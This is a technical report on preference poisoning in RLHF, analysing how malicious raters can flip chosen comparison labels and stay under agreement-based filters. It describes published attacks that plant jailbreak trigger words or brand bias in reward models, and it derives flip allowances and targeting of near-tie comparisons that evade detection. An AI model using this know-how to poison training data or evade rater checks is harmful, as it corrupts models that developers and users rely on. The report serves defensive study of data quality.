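# Malicious Raters Who Keep High Agreement Scores: How Much Can They Corrupt a Reward Model?

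## How human comparisons train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers suit the people who use it. Developers pay raters, also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, to read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A comparison is one prompt with two answers and a label that marks one as better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and use its scores to adjust the language model.

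Because the method relies on raters' labels, a dishonest rater can influence the finished model. Preference poisoning means corrupting comparisons so that the model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. The model might write overly long answers, praise a certain brand, or comply with harmful requests whenever a secret word (a trigger) appears in the prompt. Many developers guard against bad raters by checking how often each rater's labels match other people's and dropping or discounting raters who match poorly. This check can miss a rater who corrupts a few chosen comparisons and labels the rest honestly, because most of that rater's labels still match.

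### From a label to a score

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. One answer gives four clear steps and the other rambles, so the rater marks the first. The dataset then includes the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but usually not how sure the rater was. In Anthropic's early data collection, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recorded how strongly each rater preferred an answer, but they discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight.

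For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Each ranking gives a comparison for every possible pair of answers, so four answers produce 6 comparisons and nine produce 36. One dishonest ranking can therefore put dozens of corrupted comparisons into the data. These do less damage than the same number spread across different prompts, because the training loss averages over the pairs from each prompt.

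The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about people, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the reward gap is r(A) − r(B). The predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 50% at a gap of 0, 88% at a gap of 2, and 12% at a gap of −2. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap. Bai and colleagues tested whether raters' choices matched these predicted rates. They matched very closely for models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness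 comparisons were slightly under-confident.

Training consists of adjusting the reward model to make a loss as small as possible, and for each comparison the loss is

−log σ(reward gap)

with the gap taken as the score of the answer marked better minus the score of the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, still describes the objective based on this formula as the most common one for reward models.

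Suppose a partly trained reward model scores the better of two answers 2 points above the worse one. If the rater marks the better answer, the loss is −log 0.881, or 0.127. If the rater commits a flip, deliberately marking the worse answer as better, the gap changes sign and the loss is −log 0.119, or 2.127. The two losses differ by exactly 2, the size of the gap, and the same is true for any gap. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built part of their attack in *RLHFPoison* on this fact, looking for flips with a small gap because those least disturb what the model has otherwise learned.

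How much a label changes the model depends on the slope of the loss. At a gap of 2, the slope's magnitude is 0.119 for an honest label, which widens the gap, and 0.881 for a flipped label, which narrows it. The flipped label's effect is about seven times as large (own arithmetic from the formula). When the model already ranks a pair correctly and confidently, a flipped label therefore changes it much more than an honest one does.

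A single label does not determine the gap, however strongly it pulls, because the model has to fit many labels at once. Suppose 100 comparisons are so alike that the reward model must give them all the same gap, and honest raters prefer the first kind of answer in 88 of them. The loss is then lowest at a gap of log(88/12), which is about 2. Reversing 10 of those 88 labels lowers the best-fitting gap to 1.27. Reversing 38 lowers it to zero, and reversing 39 makes the model prefer the worse kind of answer. These figures are this report's own calculation for an artificial case, and real reward models do not divide comparisons into isolated groups. But the example shows why the poison share, the corrupted fraction of all training comparisons, can mislead. The 39 flips that reverse the model's preference are 39% of the group but only 0.039% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

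The grouping matters because reward models are trained on so few comparisons of any single answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with the public "arenas" that rank whole chatbots, where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modelling, raters typically compare an answer with only one other answer, once. The model must therefore score answers by their features, so a label on one answer shifts the scores of others that resemble it. This makes RLHF economical, but it also means that a flipped label affects the scores of answers outside the comparison the rater mislabelled.

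Sun and colleagues also derived the Bradley-Terry formula from assumptions about raters. They assume that every answer has a fixed true value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between a rater's biases on the two answers is drawn at random from a logistic distribution, independent of the content. Under these assumptions, honest disagreement is noise that averages out with enough data. Flips aimed at one subject break the assumption of independence because they always bias the labels in the same direction. But the loss has no term for who made a label or why, so it treats a flip exactly like an honest difference of opinion. Malicious raters can hide their flips among many such differences. The InstructGPT raters, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

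### From the score to the finished model

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve and that users will eventually talk to. In the classic procedure, developers train it from the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty grows as the policy's answers drift from those of the model it started as. Without this penalty, the policy can start producing odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. PPO thus maximizes the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A malicious rater can influence this stage only through the reward model, and a corrupted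 reward model need not yield a corrupted policy, because the policy can learn a planted behaviour only if it sometimes produces that behaviour and gets rewarded for it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, reward minus drift. The policy that best meets this goal gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled. Solving this formula for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, so the comparisons can train the policy directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with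 much simpler implementation and more stable training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO weights each comparison by how wrongly the policy currently orders its two answers, so a flipped label gets a large weight when the policy has the comparison right, as it does with a reward model. In DPO, however, the corrupted label affects the policy without first passing through a separate model.

### What a rater can corrupt

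Published attacks differ in how much of a comparison the attacker controls, and their results apply to raters only to the extent that raters have the same control.

Any rater can flip labels on the comparisons in their queue. Wang and colleagues argued that annotators typically can't do more than this, and criticized earlier work for assuming they could. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) likewise limits a label-flipping attacker to a fixed dataset, with no ability to generate new pairs. The attacker in *RLHFPoison* still has an advantage over any single rater. The method searches an entire public dataset of 330,000 comparisons for cases where the rejected answer is longer, scores them with a reward model trained on the clean data, keeps those with the smallest gaps in score between the two answers, and flips the ones with the greatest difference in length. A rater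 sees only their own queue and has to choose by eye, so each flip probably does less than one chosen by *RLHFPoison*, at least where the aim is to stay unnoticed.

Some raters also write the prompts. At Anthropic, the same person wrote a message to the model, read two replies and picked one. At OpenAI, raters wrote prompts mainly for the first models, and most later prompts came from customers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who does both jobs, as raters did at Anthropic. The attacker ends a harmful request with a secret word and marks the more harmful reply as better, so that the model might learn to comply whenever the word appears. The model still writes the replies, so the attacker can only choose between the ones it generates. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer can prevent this attack by having different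 people write the prompts and compare the replies. Anthropic had not explored this because having one person do both gave good results.

To insert whole new pairs, an attacker needs control of the prompt, both answers and the label. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, studied an attacker who wants a model to speak well or badly of some entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer. They had another language model rewrite good replies to mention the entity in the desired tone. They then added 3,500 pairs containing such replies to a public dataset of about 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to a 44,000-comparison part of Anthropic's public dataset. In most of the pairs added to the larger set, the planted reply competes with one that people had already rejected. A careful reviewer might well agree with the label, since the planted reply could be the better of the two.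 Someone who publishes or contributes to an open dataset can insert pairs this way, but a person paid to choose between two given answers rarely can. The number of inserted pairs is also a poor guide to how many flipped labels would have the same effect.

### One label per comparison

Whether anyone notices a flip depends first on whether anyone else labelled the same comparison, and usually nobody did. Ouyang and colleagues listed among their limitations that most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, "for cost reasons". *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also makes a statistical case for single labels, arguing from theory and experiment that when examples are cheap and labels expensive, labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few several times, provided the raters are good enough. A budget of 30,000 labels can cover 30,000 different comparisons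 once or 10,000 comparisons three times, and the reward model usually gains more from the variety.

Some datasets do have several labels per comparison, mostly for research on disagreement. MultiPref used 227 raters and has four labels for every comparison, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the subject. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref but kept only one of the four labels, chosen at random, to imitate typical data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one dataset with three to five raters per comparison and another where most comparisons have a single rater and only a small subset has more.

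When three raters label a comparison and the majority decides, two honest raters who agree outvote one flipped label, but when only one rater labels it, a flipped label goes straight into training. Single labelling also limits what a developer can know about a rater, because agreement can be measured only on the overlap set, the comparisons that more than one person has labelled. If 5% of a rater's 1,000 comparisons are in that set, their agreement score is based on 50 labels, and the other 950 go into training unchecked. Some overlap sets are a far smaller share of the data. Bai and colleagues did not filter raters by agreement, and when they checked agreement afterwards, they used about 320 comparisons from a collection of roughly 140,000 (0.2%, own arithmetic).

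Poisoning experiments offer evidence on how many corrupted comparisons are enough to bias a reward model or plant a trigger in it, but they count labels and seldom track which raters they came from. Research on rater reliability offers evidence on whether checking agreement on the overlap set would reveal the rater who made the corrupted comparisons, though few of these studies go on to train a reward model.

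## How developers select, drop and weight raters by agreement

Developers can use agreement to decide which raters to hire, which to remove later, and how much weight to give each remaining label. Published accounts of data collection describe hiring and removal in some detail, but weighting appears mostly in research papers that work with existing datasets.

### Hiring raters

OpenAI relied on agreement mainly when hiring. For InstructGPT it recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and it chose them with a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and answers, meaning anything toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise likely to stir strong feelings. They also ranked several answers to customers' prompts. Researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how well each candidate agreed with them. Candidates then wrote answers to a few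 delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The cut-offs were 75% agreement on both flags and rankings and a 6 for the writing, but OpenAI did not apply these strictly and made the final choice by judgement.

Agreement in this test means agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so a candidate could pass while differing from most other raters. *HPSv3* (2025), which covers preferences between generated images, describes a similar test that compares candidates with professional artists. Twenty artists labelled 600 pairs of images, and a candidate had to judge at least 16 out of 20 randomly chosen pairs correctly. Someone who clicks at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, and someone who is right on 80% of pairs would pass 63% of the time (own calculation, treating the pairs as independent).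 The test therefore stops nearly all random clickers but also turns away many decent raters. It can't identify a candidate who plans to corrupt labels later, because that person can take the test honestly.

Anthropic judged raters by their writing rather than filtering them by agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they spot-checked the conversations. Roughly 20 prolific workers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed them, an average of 4% each (own arithmetic). The researchers looked mainly at how sophisticated and varied these workers' dialogues were, drew up a list of people to keep working with, and banned a small number of workers for very poor data. A prolific worker who wrote well but had unusual preferences could have stayed on the list.

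### Removing raters and labels

The chip company NVIDIA has published the fullest description of removal, in papers on its open HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters from Scale AI scored answers for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on the five-point helpfulness scale. Scale AI put every annotation through at least two human reviews and some automated checks. It also removed the annotations of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently agreed poorly with others. The paper gives no cut-off for either criterion. In total, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations, for these and other reasons.

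With so many raters, any two rarely scored the same items. A rater's agreement score was therefore an average over a changing set of partners, and being paired by chance with careless ones could lower it.

Developers can also drop individual labels without judging the raters who gave them. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same raters compare the two answers directly on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the comparison if the three labels spanned more than two points or if the average rounded to zero. For example, if the labels were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would discard the comparison.

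This rule stops a single malicious rater from reversing the result of a comparison, but they can still get some comparisons removed from training. If a comparison has four or five labels and only one favours the other answer, the rule almost always discards that label and keeps the comparison. If it has exactly three, a single contrary label always removes the comparison, because the three labels either span more than two points or average out to zero (own derivation from the rule). An auditor would therefore want to know which comparisons the rule discarded and whose labels caused it.

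NVIDIA kept the rule for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger dataset of 40,476 comparisons. It hired over 6,400 raters through Scale AI and the translation company Translated. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code and fluency for other languages, and the paper reports that under-performing raters were filtered out. With three to five labels per comparison, the average rater contributed only about 19 to 32 labels to the comparisons that remained. An agreement rate of 75% measured on 30 labels has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points (own arithmetic), so a cut-off on such scores would drop some good raters and keep some bad ones.

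Much less is public about the data behind leading commercial models. In 2024 the HelpSteer2 paper complained that Meta had disclosed little more than quantities for its Llama models. These were over a million comparisons for Llama 2 and 10 million samples, across two kinds of data, for Llama 3. By 2025, according to the HelpSteer3 paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) surveyed landmark papers and found that developers' reasons for their choices about raters were often partial, implicit or missing. The detailed accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic described above date from 2022, and none of these papers shows what thresholds the laboratories or their vendors apply today.

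### How much raters agree

Some researchers report the percentage of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Others use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The kappas below are quadratic-weighted, so a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" counts far more than one between two slight preferences. Percentages and kappas are not directly comparable. For example, if raters choose between two answers and each is picked half the time, 72.6% agreement gives an unweighted kappa of 0.45 (own arithmetic).

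*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports percentage agreement for raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately, and for raters who gave a single overall preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, computed using all the individual labels.

| Data | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
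| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Raters with researchers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, helpfulness | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, safety | 66.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, one overall preference | 61.7% |
| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues | All labels | kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, from Zhang and colleagues | All labels, preferences derived from scores | kappa 0.389 |
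| HelpSteer2-Preference | Before filtering | kappa 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | After filtering | kappa 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | After filtering | kappa 0.890 |

OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with each other slightly more than its screened raters did. The unscreened raters came from the same vendors but produced none of the training data. This comparison was not a controlled test of the screening, which was partly meant to select raters sensitive to harmful content. But the InstructGPT figures are no evidence that screening against researchers' labels made raters more consistent with one another.

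The kappas above 0.8 describe only the labels left after filtering. HelpSteer2-Preference keeps the three closest labels for each comparison and discards the comparison if even those diverge. This automatically raises agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878. A buyer who sees only the 0.878 learns little about the raters.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that raters were careless, either. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues examined these cases and found that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The wording of the task also affects agreement. In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed less when they had to combine helpfulness and safety into one verdict.

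Coyne argues that the right check depends on why the developer consults raters. If raters stand in for the designers, it makes sense to test them against the designers' own labels. If there is a fact to get right, agreement among raters is some evidence that they have found it. But if raters represent the public, removing dissenters discards some of the views they were hired to provide. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two datasets that filtered out raters whose answers were highly inconsistent. The majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The filter tested consistency rather than agreement with others, but the result shows that removing raters can change the data considerably. A developer who wants to keep honest raters with minority views has to set a lenient threshold, which also gives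 malicious raters more room to flip labels.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Weighting is a compromise that keeps every rater but counts some more than others. Developers must estimate each rater's reliability, usually without knowing the correct labels. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers from their labels alone.

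Developers can use agreement to judge raters because it reflects how often each rater is right. Suppose every comparison has a correct label, either answer is equally likely to be better, and raters make their mistakes independently. In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben agree on 82% of comparisons, and each agrees with Cal on 58%. If all three do better than chance, Ana and Ben must each be right 90% of the time and Cal 60%. Under the same assumptions, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT raters would mean that each rater gives the correct label 84% of the time, if they were all equally accurate.

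The Dawid-Skene model allows for more than a single accuracy. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each possible true label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. The matrix for rater j then has nine entries,

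C⁽ʲ⁾(t, k) = P(rater j gives label k when the true label is t)

and each row adds up to 1. A rater who often avoids choosing would have high numbers in the "tie" column. A rater who reverses every label would have high numbers in the wrong corners, and would be as informative as a perfect rater, because the model would learn to read their labels backwards.

The hidden true labels and the matrices depend on each other, so the algorithm estimates them in alternation. It can start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then works out each rater's matrix by counting how often they gave each label when the current guess was "first", "second" or "tie". With these matrices it calculates a new probability for each possible true label t of a comparison:

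P(t | labels) ∝ π(t) × the product, over the raters who labelled it, of C⁽ʲ⁾(t, their label)

Here π(t) is the overall share of comparisons with true label t, which the algorithm also estimates. It repeats the two steps until its estimates stop changing. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum instead of the best overall solution.

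The inferred label can contradict the majority. Suppose Ana, who is right 90% of the time, marks the first answer as better, while Cal and a fourth rater, both right 60% of the time, mark the second. In a simple version without ties, the odds in favour of the first answer are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, which gives Ana's label an 80% probability of being correct (own example). If Ana is honest, this recovers a label that a majority vote would have discarded, but it would also let a dishonest rater with a good record overrule two honest ones.

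### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues use these estimates in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a method they released in July 2026. After the alternating procedure converges, they average the three entries of a rater's matrix that represent correct labels, which gives the rater a reliability score between 0 and 1.

A rater who labels at random scores 1/3 on this measure, whatever labels they favour. A rater who never marks a tie scores at most 2/3, even if they pick the better answer every time there is one, because they get every true tie wrong (own derivations from the definition). The mean score in MultiPref was 0.646, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. An auditor therefore can't take 0.646 to mean that the typical rater was wrong about a third of the time when choosing between two answers.

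The next step gives each comparison its most probable true label. If that label is a tie, RGPO removes the comparison from training. For the rest, it measures how strongly the reliable raters agree. It sets aside tie votes and gives each remaining rater a share of the vote, in proportion to their reliability score, so that the shares add up to 1. If P is the total share behind the first answer, the disagreement is the binary entropy

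H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the shares split evenly. The consistency is s = 1 − H, and the weight is

w = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as s/λ grows, and λ sets how steeply the weight rises with consistency. RGPO then multiplies the comparison's DPO loss by w.

If four raters have reliability scores of 0.75, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50, and the first three prefer the first answer, that answer's share is 2.0/2.5, or 80%. This gives an entropy of 0.72 and a consistency of 0.28. With λ set to 1, the comparison's weight is 0.64. It would be 0.88 if all four agreed and 0.50 if the shares were evenly split (own example). The weight always stays between 0.5 and 1, whatever the value of λ, so a heavily contested comparison that isn't removed still gets more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

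Because the shares always add up to 1, the weight also doesn't depend on how reliable the raters are as a group. A comparison on which four poor raters agree gets the same weight as one on which four excellent raters agree. If only one rater expresses a preference, that rater's share is 100%, the entropy is zero and the comparison gets the maximum weight. The formulas therefore give no protection for comparisons with a single label, which are the usual kind.

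#### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref, whose 227 raters had labelled an average of about 184 each (own arithmetic). A few raters scored below 0.4. The researchers attribute this mainly to those raters having labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a new rater could look unreliable for the same reason.

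Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with ordinary DPO won 43.7% of its contests against a GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. RGPO raised this to 46.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, RGPO raised the win rate adjusted for answer length from 35.6% to 38.3%. For the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, combining RGPO with SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 69.1% to 85.4%. But adding RGPO to DPO lowered Qwen's Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

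Most of the improvement came from inferring better labels. With Llama and DPO, the inferred labels without the consistency weights gave a length-adjusted win rate of 37.5%, so the weights added less than a point. The inference step also marked 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and RGPO did not train on either kind of tie. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing contested comparisons. To address this, the researchers removed the comparisons that raters said they were least confident about, which helped less than RGPO did, but raters' confidence is only a rough guide to whether they disagree with each other.

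The second dataset, HelpSteer2, gives more reason for doubt because it does not include rater identities. Huang and colleagues assigned raters by label position instead, treating all first labels as coming from one rater, all second labels as coming from another, and so on up to six, although about 1,000 people had produced the labels. RGPO still helped, and with SimPO it raised Llama's unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.3% to 25.6%. The researchers argue that the positions capture real differences in labelling behaviour. But since RGPO improved results without data on who labelled what, much of its benefit probably comes from something other than identifying reliable people.

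None of these experiments included a saboteur, which is the larger gap for a developer worried about sabotage. The paper mentions that some raters may supply adversarial labels, but it tests only ordinary disagreement about helpfulness. It also trains language models directly, so it does not show how a reward model would respond to the same weights.

### The assumption of constant reliability

The Dawid-Skene model gives each rater a confusion matrix, which assumes that the rater's chance of choosing each label depends only on the true label. If the first answer is better, a rater is equally likely to say so whether the prompt concerns a recipe, a contract or a drug overdose. RGPO inherits this assumption, along with the assumption that raters err independently. Independence lets the model multiply the raters' probabilities, but it would fail for raters who coordinate.

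Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, make reliability even simpler. They want to learn from chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers and click on one, without any incentive to choose carefully. Their solution is to generate the answers with two different models, A and B, and to describe each user by an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1:

P(user picks A's answer) = ½ + η (p − ½)

where p is the share of all people who would prefer A's answer to that prompt. If people prefer A 70% of the time on average and a user picks A 60% of the time, that user's η is 0.5. A similar alternating procedure estimates η for everyone, and the developer keeps only the users above some level. The estimate uses nothing about the prompts or answers except which model wrote each answer. A user who always clicks on the worse answer would need a negative η, which the model doesn't allow, though such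 a user would presumably score near zero and be removed.

An honest rater can easily violate the assumption of one fixed level of accuracy. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of 800 everyday comparisons and 60% of 200 medical ones, for an overall accuracy of 88%. On one medical comparison, two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time disagree with this rater. A model that assumes 88% accuracy everywhere calculates a 57% chance that the rater's label is correct and adopts it. Using the rater's 60% accuracy on medical comparisons, the chance would be 22% (own example, for comparisons without ties), so the rater's accuracy on everyday comparisons has led the model to overrule two colleagues who are probably right.

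A rater's accuracy may well differ from one subject to another. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people mostly have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but often lack them when the question concerns values or an unfamiliar subject. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed over whether and how a model should refuse a request. These findings make it especially doubtful that raters are as reliable on safety questions as on others, but they don't show how much the same person's accuracy changes between subjects.

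Huang and colleagues say their scores allow for difficulty, so a rater who happens to get many ambiguous comparisons isn't unfairly penalized. This is partly right, because when the true label is uncertain, the model divides a disagreement among several possible labels. But the matrix has no entry for the subject of a comparison, so it cannot record that a rater is reliable on recipes and poor on medicine.

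A developer can weight individual comparisons instead of raters. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give each comparison a weight and adjust it according to whether the comparison helps the trained reward model predict a small, trusted set of labels. They trained a reward model on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with a trusted set of science, mathematics and coding questions. The learned weights reduced the model's loss on new questions of that kind by 15% compared with equal weights. Because the method never estimates a rater's reliability, it does not assume that a rater is equally reliable on every subject. It does need trusted labels on the subjects that matter, because the weights depend on how well the model predicts the trusted set, and a flipped comparison on a subject missing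 from that set may have little effect on those predictions.

Most developers who rely on agreement scores lack an overlap set for every subject, so they have to assume that a rater's record on the overlap set holds for the rest of that rater's work. An honest rater's record is at least a fair average if the overlap set resembles the rest. A rater who chooses which comparisons to corrupt is deliberately making the assumption false.

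## What a camouflaged rater is, and how many flips an agreement threshold allows

A camouflaged rater is a malicious rater who labels most comparisons as an honest person would and flips a chosen few to serve a single aim. This definition depends partly on the rater's intent, which a developer can't observe. Several other kinds of rater can have the same agreement score, and some can produce the same labels.

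### Raters who resemble a saboteur

The numbers in this section are this report's own calculations for a rater whose honest labels would match a colleague's on 80% of comparisons.

A careless rater doesn't choose which comparisons to get wrong. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between carelessness and malice with the navigation app Waze. Some drivers report traffic carelessly, whereas an attacker might report a jam on a clear road to keep other drivers off it. Suppose a rater who normally agrees with a colleague on 80% of comparisons guesses on a fifth of them. The guesses match the colleague's labels only half the time, so the agreement score falls to 74%. A camouflaged rater gets the same score by flipping the labels on 7.5% of comparisons, if honest labels on those comparisons would have matched 90% of the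 time. The flips all push the reward model in the same direction, whereas the guesses mostly cancel out in training.

A rater who reverses every label agrees with colleagues only 20% of the time, so almost any agreement threshold would catch them. This rater isn't camouflaged and may not be malicious, since someone who misread the instructions could produce the same labels.

An honest dissenter is harder to classify, for example one who believes that a model should answer medical questions that most raters want it to refuse. A saboteur who pretends to hold that view would give the same labels, so no statistic calculated from the labels can distinguish the two. The developer can ask raters for their reasons, or can decide whether to train on such labels regardless of motive.

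Some honest raters are weak in one subject, like the rater in the earlier example who was right on 95% of 800 everyday comparisons and 60% of 200 medical ones. A camouflaged rater who would be right on 95% of both sets but deliberately flips 78 of the medical labels would get almost the same scores. Separate scores for each subject would therefore reveal a problem but couldn't distinguish between these two raters. The direction of the errors is more informative, because a rater who doesn't know the subject has no reason to favour one kind of answer.

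Finally, raters can collude by flipping the same comparisons. Two colluders then agree with each other wherever their work overlaps, which raises both their scores. They also lower the scores of honest raters who share comparisons with them.

| Rater | What the rater does | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Labels everything honestly | 80% |
| Careless | Guesses on 20% of comparisons | 74% |
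| Always wrong | Reverses every label | 20% |
| Honest dissenter | Sincerely prefers the opposite answer on 7.5% | 74% |
| Weak in one subject | Guesses on the 15% that concern that subject | 74% |
| Colluding | Flips 7.5%, as do a fifth of the colleagues who label the same comparisons | 75.2% |
| Camouflaged, working alone | Flips 7.5% | 74% |

In the last four rows, an ordinary honest label would match 90% of the time on the affected comparisons. A threshold of 70% would remove only the rater who is always wrong. Raising it to 75% would also remove the careless rater, the dissenter, the weak rater and the lone saboteur, but not the colluder.

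Developers can look for colluders by comparing raters in pairs instead of averaging their agreement. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses the Dawid-Skene assumption that honest raters make their errors independently. If this holds, the honest raters' agreement rates with everyone else follow a simple mathematical pattern, and the method looks for a group of raters who fit it. To decide which group is honest, the method needs either one trusted rater or an assumption that most raters are honest. With two possible labels, it also needs more than four honest raters. Honest dissenters who share an outlook would break the independence assumption too, so the method might class them with the adversaries.

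### Deriving the allowance

The number of flips that a threshold permits follows from a short calculation (own derivation). Let a be the agreement rate that a rater would reach by labelling everything honestly, and let t be the rate that honest labels would reach on the comparisons the rater targets. The rater reverses their honest label on a fraction f of all their comparisons. With only two possible labels, each reversal turns a match into a mismatch or a mismatch into a match. Agreement on the flipped comparisons therefore changes from t to 1 − t, a loss of 2t − 1, and the measured agreement over all comparisons is

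a − f(2t − 1)

If the developer keeps raters who score at least T, and t is above one half, the rater stays as long as

f ≤ (a − T) / (2t − 1)

The right-hand side is the rater's allowance, the maximum share of comparisons they can flip. With a = 0.80, T = 0.70 and t = 0.90, it is 12.5%, or 125 flips in 1,000 comparisons. If the developer checked 100 of this rater's comparisons, they would find about 30 disagreements, compared with 20 for an honest rater of the same ability. Roughly 11 of the 30 would come from flips, and the other 19 would be ordinary differences of opinion.

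The threshold allows many more flips when the rater targets comparisons on which honest people often disagree. In the table, a stays at 0.80 and T at 0.70.

| Honest agreement on the targeted comparisons (t) | Agreement lost by 100 flips in 1,000 labels | Most flips allowed in 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 points | 111 |
| 0.90 | 8 points | 125 |
| 0.80 | 6 points | 166 |
| 0.70 | 4 points | 250 |
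| 0.60 | 2 points | 500 |
| 0.55 | 1 point | no limit |

For t = 0.55, the formula gives an allowance of 100%. The rater couldn't use all of it, because someone who matches colleagues 80% of the time overall can't have a match rate of only 55% on every comparison. At most 44% of their comparisons could be near-ties of this kind, and only if all their other labels matched. Flipping all of these near-ties would lower the score to about 75.6%, so a threshold of 70% would not remove this rater.

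The Bradley-Terry formula connects these agreement rates to reward gaps. If two honest raters each pick the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a flip lowers expected agreement on that comparison by (2p − 1)². This drop is 0.58 at a reward gap of 2 but only 0.06 at a gap of 0.5. The *RLHFPoison* attack tends to select comparisons with small gaps, so its flips would also tend to have little effect on agreement.

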